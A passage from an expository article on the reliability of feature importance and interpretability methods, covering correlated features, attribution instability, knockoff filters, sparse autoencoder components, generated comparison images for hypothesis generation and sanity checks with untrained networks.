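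*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) introduces a test for this in random forests. Each tree places a case in a leaf with a few training cases and bases its prediction on them. The average distance between the case and those training cases shows how far the forest is extrapolating. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers, which is certain to be independent of everything else. The analyst then shuffles each feature in turn and tests whether the distances are larger than after shuffling the random column.

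In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of eight features and a little noise, and two of the features had a correlation of 0.75. The test gave the correlated pair p-values of about 0.0001, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also worked for two features that were uncorrelated but still dependent, the sine and cosine of the same angle. In another simulation, six of the eight features were in correlated blocks. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first.

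The test stops working when there are many features, because all distances become similar. With 50 to 150 cases, it performed poorly long before the number of features reached 250. One of the gene studies that Foote and Krizanc mention has 136 patients and 12,600 genes. For such data, they first compress correlated genes into a few components and test those, so the scores no longer refer to single genes.

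### Noise features that outrank real ones

Correlation can also push features with no effect of their own to the top of a ranking. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated 1,000 cases with five features and the outcome

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

The other three features, X₃ to X₅, are not in the formula. The team trained random forests and scored each feature by how much the splits on it reduced the spread of the outcome, a common built-in score. X₁ and X₂ scored highest when all the features were independent, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. But when the team lowered the correlation between X₁ and X₂ to 0.5 and left the other pairs at 0.8, all three noise features scored higher than both real ones.

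The reversal occurs because X₃ is correlated with both real features, which makes it a better single predictor than either. The outcome has a variance of 4. Its covariance with X₁ is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.75. Its covariance with X₃ is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which gives a correlation of 0.80. Testing each feature alone against the outcome exposes a suppressor, but here it would give the same wrong order. The conditional importance of X₃ is zero because it adds nothing once X₁ and X₂ are known.

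Fröhlich and colleagues propose removing the correlation during training. Whenever the forest considers a split on a feature, it reweights the cases so that this feature is no longer correlated with the others. The scores improved consistently in their simulations. However, strong weighting reduces the effective number of cases, and the predictions get worse.

### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

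On real data, feature importance rankings often change when researchers retrain a model. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) trained common kinds of models on many random splits of public datasets and compared the rankings. The rankings were often less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings, and no scoring method was the most stable in every case. High accuracy on held-out data is therefore no evidence that the same features would rank at the top after retraining.

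Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. They define three properties that one might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if a feature with a higher score in that model always ranks higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties.

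The theorem assumes that, for correlated features j and k, one trained model can score j higher and another can score k higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the model that scores k higher. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete. The team also checked the proof by computer, using the proof language Lean.

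The proof is short, so the main question is how often its assumption holds. It holds when two features are interchangeable, meaning that the outcome depends on both equally and the training procedure treats all columns alike. Either order is then equally likely. Correlation alone is not enough. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much. It is unclear how large the difference in effects must be to fix the order. In one of the team's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the order stopped changing once the two effects were 1.1 and 0.9. In another, it still changed in 48% of comparisons at that difference.

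In a standard breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei in a sample have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models trained with different random seeds, the two features' ranking order differed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

To see how common this is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A dataset counted as unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 were ranked in their less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features and 35% among smaller ones.

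Part of that gap arises because a dataset with more features has more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for the dataset to count as unstable. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets in which the most important feature changes. The survey did not measure that, since the unstable pair could be two features near the bottom of the ranking. The share of datasets with an unreliable top-ranked feature is probably lower.

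Gradient boosting is especially prone to this problem. The feature that happens to be used in the first tree captures the signal it shares with correlated features, so later trees use those features less. Caraker and colleagues derived from a simplified model that the first feature should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the others, where ρ is the correlation. This factor is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but the measured value was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Random forests build their trees independently, so the factor should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. Adding trees to a boosted model doesn't have this effect. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), one very large model can even make the instability worse.

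Observational SHAP reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, if two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9 and a model uses only the first, their interventional scores have typical sizes of 1 and 0, while their observational scores have typical sizes of 0.63 and 0.45. If retraining produces a model that uses only the second feature, the order still reverses. Caraker and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for observational scores, but their experiment on the question provides little evidence because it used a software setting that computes what Chen and colleagues call interventional scores.

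### Groups, averages and ties

The simplest remedy is to score correlated features as a group. If we shuffle both columns of the opening example together, the prediction is off by x′ − x and the error rises to 2, for every value of a. The group's score is stable because it doesn't depend on how much the model relies on each feature. It also doesn't show which feature in the group matters, so finding that out requires an experiment.

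Another remedy is to train many models and average their scores, as Caraker and colleagues do in a method they call DASH. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, and interchangeable features end up with nearly equal scores. In simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, features within correlated groups changed order 16–19% of the time without averaging and 3–4% of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, averaging over 25 models only reduced the rate from 45% to 30%. The paper reports 0% with 50 models, but the team had only 50 models to draw from, so repeated averages would have been nearly or exactly the same. Reducing the rate to 5% for this pair would take about 120 models, according to their formula.

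Where the average scores are close, the honest result is a tie. For M models, Caraker and colleagues compute

Z = average difference between the two scores ÷ (standard deviation of the difference ÷ √M)

and report a tie if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. A tie gives up completeness, the third property in the theorem, and keeps the ranking stable. A paper that reports "perimeter or area" as its candidate marker is less likely to be contradicted by the next training run.

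None of this corrects a ranking that is stable but wrong. Fröhlich and colleagues averaged their scores over 1,000 simulated datasets, and the noise features still ranked highest.

### Knockoffs: a decoy for every feature

To reject features like X₃, a method has to test whether each feature adds information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. When there are thousands of features, it also has to limit how many pass by chance. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that does both, called model-X knockoffs. A feature is null if the outcome is independent of it once all the other features are known, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of selected features that are null. Model-X knockoffs keeps this rate below a chosen limit q by giving every feature a decoy.

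A shuffled copy of X₃ would make a poor decoy because it would no longer be correlated with X₁ and X₂. The real X₃ would easily score higher than the copy and look like a discovery. A decoy has to keep the correlations and lose only the feature's own link to the outcome. The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate how the features vary together. The outcome plays no part in this, so cases without a recorded outcome can help.
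2. Generate the decoys without looking at the outcome, in such a way that swapping any set of features with their decoys leaves the joint distribution unchanged. For normally distributed features, the decoys need the same covariances with each other as the originals have. Decoy j needs the same covariance with every other feature as feature j has. Its covariance with feature j itself is the variance of feature j minus a number sⱼ, which should be as large as the mathematics allows so that the two are easy to tell apart.
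3. Train one model on the features and decoys together, and compute an importance score Zⱼ for each feature and Z̃ⱼ for its decoy. The size of a lasso weight will do, and so will a score from a random forest. The test statistic is

 Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ

4. Select every feature whose W is at least τ, where

 τ = smallest t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

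The threshold works because a null feature and its decoy are interchangeable, so the null feature's W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a W of −t or less therefore estimates how many null features have a W of t or more. If 30 features have a W of at least 0.2 and two have a W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (1 + 2) ÷ 30 = 0.1, which just meets a limit of 10%. Since the numerator is at least 1, with a limit of 10% the method selects either at least ten features or none.

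The guarantee holds for any number of cases and features, any relationship between features and outcome, and any importance score that treats features and decoys alike. It applies to the average over repeated studies, so a particular list can contain a larger share of false discoveries than q. It also doesn't give the probability that any single feature on the list is real.

The knockoff method assumes that the cases are independent of one another and that the distribution of the features is known. Several samples from the same patient would violate the first assumption, and the second is almost never exactly true outside designed experiments. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) analyses how far a feature and its decoy depart from being interchangeable when the assumed distribution is wrong. In simulations by Candès and colleagues, the false discovery rate stayed below the 10% limit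 even when the covariance estimate was off by nearly 100%, though the method lost about a fifth of its power to find real features. Their estimates mostly erred by fitting the data at hand too closely, which tends to make the method too cautious, so other kinds of error could do more harm.

Strong correlation reduces power even if the distribution is right. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and equal values of s, the largest possible s is 0.2, so each decoy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original and is hard to distinguish from it. If the two columns are identical, the decoys become exact copies, every W is zero, and the method selects nothing. This is correct by definition, because each column is null given the other.

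Candès and colleagues therefore combined knockoffs with grouping to look for genetic variants linked to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Their data covered 377,749 variants in 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. They grouped variants with correlations above 0.5, used a random fifth of the people to choose one representative per group, and tested the representatives. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data, but each discovery was a group of neighbouring variants.

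"Null" also has a narrower meaning than "spurious". A suppressor adds predictive information to the other features, so it is not null, and knockoffs can select it. The same is true of potassium in the tubes that stood overnight. Knockoffs protect against selecting features that look predictive by chance or only because they correlate with other features, but not against faults in data collection.

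### Decoys for sparse autoencoder components

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of components, so some will match any outcome by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to this problem, using components from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Of 32,768 components, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences, built normally distributed decoys, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to components and decoys together. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method set a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 components.

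Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the components carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a component can also miss the threshold if it overlaps with another one or if there were too few sentences. The selected components' W is on average 5.4 times the typical size among the rest, which Enkhbayar cites as a sign of clear separation, but selecting the components with the highest W produces such a gap by itself. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values as a mark of misleading components, although null components produce negative values by chance about half the time.

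The 10% limit is also uncertain because the method treats the components of the sparse autoencoder as normally distributed. They are far from it, since they are zero for most inputs and positive for the rest. One of the top ten was active on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the normal distribution is an approximation but did not test how much the mismatch matters, for example by simulating an outcome from known components and counting the false discoveries. The results also come from a single random set of decoys, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% is on the training sentences.

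Even a perfect run would have shown only that the selected components are associated with sentiment in these reviews. The logistic regression was a separate model trained on the sentiment labels, so its weights don't show whether Pythia relies on those components when it processes a sentence.

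## Turning a heat map or internal feature into something that can be measured

To turn a heat map into a hypothesis, researchers have to name a property of the highlighted parts and say whether it raises or lowers the prediction. The heat maps of the retina, for instance, did not show which property of the optic disc differed between the sexes.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) give the example of a network that detects cats. A heat map may highlight the whiskers, but it doesn't show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog. They also computed a heat map for a network that predicts age from a photograph of a face. It highlighted almost everything, because nearly every part of a face changes with age.

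To find a property that people can measure without the model, researchers can generate pairs of images for which the model's predictions differ and ask people to describe the difference. They can also pick sparse autoencoder components that predict the outcome and have a language model describe them.

### Generated comparison images

The method starts from a trained predictor and a collection of images. Following the predictor's gradient alone to change the pixels can produce unrealistic images. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with their age predictor, the predicted age changed but the picture no longer looked like a real face, because most combinations of pixels are not faces and the gradient leads to those combinations.

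They therefore added a second model that generates only realistic faces. It was a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates images from lists of numbers, and the other learns to tell these images from real ones, which forces the first to improve. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the predictor and confirm on held-out data that it predicts the outcome.
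2. Train the generator on the same kind of images.
3. Start from a random generated image and adjust the generator's numbers in small steps so that the prediction rises or falls. The altered image is called a morph.
4. Show pairs of images to people outside the research team. They guess which image has the higher prediction, learn the right answer after each pair, and finally describe the difference in their own words.
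5. Group the descriptions. A feature that many people name independently becomes a candidate.
6. Ask other people to rate that feature in real images, and compare the ratings with the predictor's output and with the recorded outcome.

Morphs are easier to compare than real photographs because any two real faces differ in many ways unrelated to the outcome. Using outside participants guards against researchers projecting their own ideas onto the morphs, as people do with inkblots.

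Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The procedure can fail in several ways. If the generator can't produce some kind of variation, the morphs won't show it. If two properties usually occur together, both may change in the morphs, and people may name the one that doesn't matter. The background can change too, for example if places with different jailing rates photograph people in front of different walls. People can only name what they have a concept for, so the method can't produce an entirely new concept.

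Medicine needs such a method. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a 2021 study in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians, but the researchers could not isolate the defects responsible. They also cite work at Google by Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), who used a generative model to explain how a network detects macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in ordinary retinal photographs. Researchers have since morphed recordings of heartbeats to look for signs of sudden cardiac death.

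### Judges' jailing decisions

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan studied 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. The outcome they studied was the judge's decision, not the defendant's later behavior. In the validation data, judges jailed 23.3% of defendants.

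A network that received only the police photograph predicted the judge's decision with an AUROC of 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised this to 0.780. To see whether the network had only rediscovered known influences, the researchers collected data on sex, age, race and skin tone. They also asked people to rate how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked, and to guess the judge's decision. The data, ratings and guesses together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

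In one example, morphing a face raised its predicted chance of jail from 13% to 41%. In the main experiment, 54 people saw 50 pairs each. They began close to chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs, whereas people who practised on real photographs averaged 51.4%. Three assistants with no other role in the project then sorted the participants' descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

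To find a second feature, the researchers needed morphs that kept grooming constant. They could not ask people to rate grooming at each of the hundreds of steps in a morph, and software did not predict the ratings accurately enough. Instead, they trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants with equal grooming and skin tone, so that neither property could improve its predictions. About 22% of the comments on the new morphs described a heavy or full face.

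A separate group of 343 people rated grooming in more than 32,000 real photographs on a nine-point scale, and another group of the same size rated how heavy the faces looked. The ratings predicted the judges' decisions as follows:

| Information used | AUROC | Variation in decisions explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 0.531 | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 0.544 | 0.4% |
| Both ratings | 0.553 | 0.6% |
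| Network's prediction from the photograph | 0.625 | 3.3% |

Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. A one-standard-deviation increase in grooming was associated with a jailing rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and the same increase in heavy-facedness with a rate 2.8 points lower.

The evidence is stronger for the heavy face than for grooming. Adjusting for grooming, the known influences and people's guesses hardly changed the heavy face's association with the decisions. The corresponding adjustment halved grooming's association and left it only borderline significant. Noisy ratings may be part of the reason. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. With about eleven ratings per photograph, the standard formula gives the average a reliability of about 0.64, so the true association is probably somewhat larger than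 measured.

The researchers also set aside 19,009 arrests and did not use them until the journal had accepted the paper. The main results were similar on those arrests. Both features seem to be new to practitioners as well. When 15 employees of a public defender's office and a legal aid society described what matters in a defendant's appearance, only a few mentioned grooming and only one mentioned something like a heavy face.

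None of this proves that judges react to these features. In a laboratory experiment with randomly morphed photographs, participants playing the judge were more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence that the features affect decisions, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

### Sparse autoencoder components as hypotheses

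*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human participants with language models. Its method, HypotheSAEs, takes a collection of texts with a recorded outcome and returns short descriptions of what predicts that outcome.

1. An existing model from OpenAI converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these lists, without using the outcome.
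2. They fit a lasso that predicts the outcome from the components, and adjust its penalty until exactly 20 components keep a weight.
3. For each of the 20, the language model GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the component strongly and ten that activate it weakly. It writes several descriptions of what distinguishes the first group, and the researchers keep the one that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.
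4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the held-out texts and records which descriptions apply to each. A regression with all 20 descriptions then tests which of them predict the outcome. A description counts as confirmed if its p-value is below 0.0025, which allows for 20 tests.

The team applied the method to three collections of text. The first contained pairs of headlines for the same article on the website Upworthy, and the outcome was which headline got more clicks. The second contained restaurant reviews on Yelp, and the outcome was the star rating. The third contained speeches to the US Congress from 2005 to 2007, and the outcome was the speaker's party. The held-out parts contained about 4,400 pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches.

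There were three competing methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network on the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly. The table lists how many of each method's 20 descriptions were confirmed, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome:

| Method | Headlines: confirmed, AUROC | Reviews: confirmed, R² | Speeches: confirmed, AUROC | Total confirmed |
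|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15, 0.69 | 15, 0.76 | 15, 0.70 | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5, 0.66 | 11, 0.58 | 8, 0.65 | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1, 0.62 | 12, 0.65 | 10, 0.64 | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3, 0.65 | 12, 0.78 | 5, 0.68 | 20 of 60 |

One confirmed finding was that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised, shocked or unprepared. Headlines that asked the reader a question directly got fewer. HypoGeniC predicted the star ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its best descriptions, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, mostly restate the rating.

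The count favours methods whose descriptions differ from one another, since two descriptions of the same thing explain the same variation in the regression. Movva and colleagues consider this a strength, because a wide range of hypotheses is more likely to include a useful one. The comparison is less even for reviews and speeches, where NLParam and HypoGeniC learned from only 20,000 texts because using all of them would have cost too much.

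The team also built three tests with known answers, in which a text was positive if it belonged to one of five or fifteen chosen topics. HypotheSAEs beat the other methods on eight of nine measures. But its descriptions matched the true topics only partly, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.47 to 0.67 out of 1. Some descriptions were too narrow, such as "New York highways" for a topic that covered roads across the Northeast.

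A confirmed description is still only an association. Upworthy showed each visitor one of the two headlines at random, so the choice of headline caused the difference in clicks. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, and randomization doesn't show which of them affected clicks. The effects were also small, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for the individual headline descriptions.

Other researchers have changed the selection step. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a 2026 paper, accounts for other recorded variables when selecting components. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, drops the lasso and tests every component, typically about ten thousand, while limiting the chance of getting more than a chosen number of false findings. Carlson objects that earlier procedures, including the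 one used for the judges, let researchers decide which hypotheses to test, so they can favour the ones they like.

Researchers can also check whether an image model uses a component by changing that component, as Marks and colleagues did with text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) changed components for bird markings, and the predicted species changed as expected. Heat maps don't allow a comparable test, although the result is still evidence about the model rather than the birds.

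### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several large comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' components did no better than classifiers that used the language model's internal activity directly. In another study, simple methods were better than sparse autoencoders at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, a Google DeepMind research team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

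In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests miss the main use of the method. In each test, the researcher names a concept in advance and then detects it or acts on it. This puts an autoencoder at a disadvantage because its components lose some of the information in the original activity. In a search for hypotheses, nobody knows the concept beforehand. A classifier for basketball players can't be used to find a new one, but an autoencoder provides a list of concepts to search through.

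The argument fits the results from headlines and speeches, though it comes from the same five researchers who developed HypotheSAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a counterexample. They used autoencoders to look for spurious correlations and faulty datasets, which is closer to a search for unknowns, and simple methods worked about as well there too.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a modest sense, to mean a concept that the researcher could not have named as the answer, even if the concept is familiar. For example, everybody knows what surprise is, and the discovery was that it predicts clicks. A sign of disease that no doctor has described is a harder case, because a language model may be unable to describe it either.

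### Components that change when the autoencoder is retrained

Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different components, according to one of three earlier studies reviewed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). The second study found that the components still span similar spaces, so combinations of one set can roughly reproduce the other. The third found that the unstable components carry little predictive signal and belong to small groups that do recur across runs. This resembles the way credit shifts within a group of correlated features.

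Ghosh and colleagues also tested how the amount of training data affects which components an autoencoder finds. They trained a reference autoencoder on a language model's activity over 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared it with autoencoders trained on less. At 5 million tokens, only 2% of components had a close counterpart in the reference, and at 50 million, 29% did. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the language model's activity nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the same components would appear if an autoencoder were trained again.

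*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports more encouraging results from autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 components, trained on text embeddings. About 70% of the components in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 components had counterparts in all the larger ones. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their components. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder of limited size learns the most common concepts first and adds rarer ones as it grows.

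HypotheSAEs also works on embeddings and uses only about a thousand components, so the more encouraging figures probably fit it better. But if the explanation is right, rare concepts are the least likely to reappear, and a sign of disease that no one has described may well be rare in the training data.

Instability across training runs matters less once a description has passed a test, because anyone can check a description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" on new headlines without the autoencoder. It still affects which hypotheses researchers find, since another run might have suggested others. Researchers can reduce this problem by training several autoencoders and reporting which descriptions recur.

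### Two measurements to report

A plausible description of a component can be wrong. Stevens and colleagues looked for a component for Brazil in the image model DINOv2 and found one that responded to their Brazilian pictures. But in a large general collection, the images that activated it most showed lamps.

Every study should therefore report how well the written description predicts the component's activity on held-out inputs, using both precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the component, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description. The Brazil component had low precision, low recall or both for the description "Brazil", but the hand-picked pictures could not show this.

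The held-out inputs should also contain the component as often as the whole collection does. Suppose a component is active in 5% of texts, and its description fits 90% of active texts and 5% of inactive ones. In a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the precision is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 95%. In the whole collection, 4.5% of texts are correct matches and 4.75% are false matches, so the precision is only 49%. HypotheSAEs chooses its descriptions using balanced samples of strongly and weakly activating texts, so its scores could overstate precision in the whole collection. Its later test on held-out texts would still detect a description that doesn't predict the outcome.

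Movva and colleagues proved how much predictive value a description can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

S of the description ≥ S of the component − d

d = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ (share of texts without the property)

The share in the second line is the component's or the description's, whichever is smaller. For a component with an S of 0.20 that is active in 5% of texts, precision and recall of 95% give a d of 0.05, so the description keeps an S of at least 0.15. If recall is only 80%, d is 0.21, which is larger than the component's S, so the description is no longer guaranteed an S above zero. It might still predict well, but finding out requires a direct test.

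The second measurement is how much of the model's accuracy the named feature recovers alone, as when Goodfire tested DNA fragment lengths by themselves:

share recovered = (AUROC of the named feature − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC of the model − 0.5)

For the judges, grooming and heavy faces together recover 0.053 ÷ 0.125, or 42%, of the network's signal. Measured by R², the share is only 18%, because R² grows roughly with the square of a predictor's strength, so researchers should state which measure they use. By either measure, most of what the network found in the photographs has not been named yet. The retinal vessel angle recovered only 12%, since people who had learned the rule scored 4 percentage points above chance and the network scored 33 points above.

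Recovering a high share of the model's accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the named feature. Ratings of heavy faces still predicted the judges' decisions after we adjust for the network's output, so they contain some information that the network missed. A high share also doesn't rule out a fault in the data. In the example of the blood tubes that stood overnight, anyone can measure potassium, and it alone recovers 100% of the model's accuracy.

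## Checking candidates against existing knowledge

Once a candidate marker has a name, researchers usually check whether anyone has already linked it to the outcome and whether a known mechanism could connect the two. A match with earlier work suggests that the method can find real markers, since nobody gave the model that information. It also makes the candidate more believable before any test, so a positive result deserves more trust.

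### Plausibility and the meaning of a positive test

Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidates. The test detects 80% of the real markers, a figure known as its power, and wrongly passes 5% of the others. If 1% of the candidates are real, the test finds 8 of the 10 real ones and passes about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only 14% of the positives are real. If 20% of the candidates are real, it finds 160 of 200 and passes 40 of 800, and 80% of the positives are real. In general, with p as the share of candidates that are real,

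share of positives that are real = power × p ÷ (power × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this dependence on p famous. A search through every human gene is probably near the 1% case, while a shortlist of genes with a known role in the disease may be closer to the 20% case.

A field's replication record gives at least a rough idea of p, though Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objects that nobody can know it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that had been studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

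Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that belief should depend on more than the p-value, but object that Ioannidis's model makes every study look like weak evidence. The calculation above has a similar flaw because it treats p-values of 0.04 and 0.0001 alike. If the test passed only 0.1% of false candidates, 89% of the positives would be real even in the 1% case. With the original test, a second positive result on new cases would raise the share that are real from 14% to 72%.

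### Recovering known markers

The usual check for a list of genes is an enrichment test, which calculates whether the list shares more genes with a known set, such as the genes involved in cell division, than would be expected by chance. If there are 20,000 genes and the known set has 200, a random list of 100 genes shares one with it on average. The probability of sharing six or more is about 1 in 2,000.

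However, databases contain thousands of known sets, and in a search through 10,000 sets of this size, about five would match that well by chance. Researchers therefore have to correct for the number of sets, which can leave no significant matches. In *Conservation Units for Anadromous Arctic Char (Salvelinus alpinus) in the Canadian Arctic*, a study of fish genomes, 89 gene categories had a p-value below 0.001 before correction, but none had one below 0.1 afterwards.

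A list of candidates can also match existing knowledge better than random lists do for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, trained a network on the activity of 60,660 genes in tumour samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. The network identified the correct tumour type, out of 33, in 93.1% of test cases. Gradient times input gave high scores to genes that a specialist would expect, such as KLK3 (the gene for prostate-specific antigen) and ALB (the gene for albumin, a liver protein). The top genes had 54 significant matches with known signatures (sets of genes whose activity changes after a particular disturbance of the cell), compared with an average of 14.9 for random sets of equally active genes.

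Grundy also scored the genes with untrained networks, whose weights were random, and made another ranking without a network, by sorting the genes by average activity. Both rankings beat the random sets too, and their matches fitted the tissues that the tumours came from. The trained network's results are therefore weaker evidence that it had learned some biology than they first appear.

Gradient times input multiplies each gene's gradient by its recorded activity, which probably explains this. If one gene's recorded activity is 100 times another's, the second gene needs a gradient 100 times as large to get the same score. Even in an untrained network, the most active genes therefore tend to get higher scores. In a liver sample, these include the genes for the liver's own products, such as albumin.

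To separate the trained network from the controls, Grundy replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type. The measure was the drop in the classification margin, which is roughly the lead of the correct type in the network's raw scores, or logits:

| Source of the ranking | Drop in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
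| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Gradient alone, trained network | below 1 |
| Random genes with matched activity | below 1 |

The trained network's rankings did best, so they reflect something learned in training, but the untrained ranking still produced about 70% of the drop. Grundy adds that the matching signatures mostly reflect the tissue rather than the cancer. Healthy livers also make albumin, so recovering ALB isn't evidence that the method can find signs of malignancy.

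The marker sets also differed between networks trained from different random starting points. Their mean Jaccard index (the number of shared genes divided by the number of genes on either list) was 0.23. Two lists of ten genes with that index would share about four. So many genes differ between tissues that very different lists can distinguish them. In *Cancer Gene Profiling through Unsupervised Discovery* (2021), even random sets of 27 genes distinguished tumour types with a balanced accuracy of 84%.

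Failure to recover a known marker is hard to interpret as well. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examined whether importance scores highlight known DNA motifs, the short sequences to which particular proteins bind. For two of the proteins, recovery was no better than chance. The networks' accuracy did not predict which motifs the scores would recover. Some tasks were nearly solvable from the overall composition of the DNA. A network that solves a task that way doesn't need the motif, so even a perfect importance score would not highlight it.

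### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Researchers had used untrained networks as a control for heat maps years earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heat map changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if its heat maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps do not explain how the images relate to the labels.

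Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when the weights were random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores bore no relation to the original signs as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible much longer, because both methods multiply by the input and so copy part of the picture into the map. An analyst who looked only for bright areas could have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

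Grundy's untrained networks showed much the same effect with genes instead of pixels. The experiment also showed that a score can pass the 2018 tests, and so depend on what a network has learned, but still be useless for finding markers. The plain gradient had passed those tests, but it matched no known signatures in the tumour data, and replacing the genes it ranked highest hardly affected the output.

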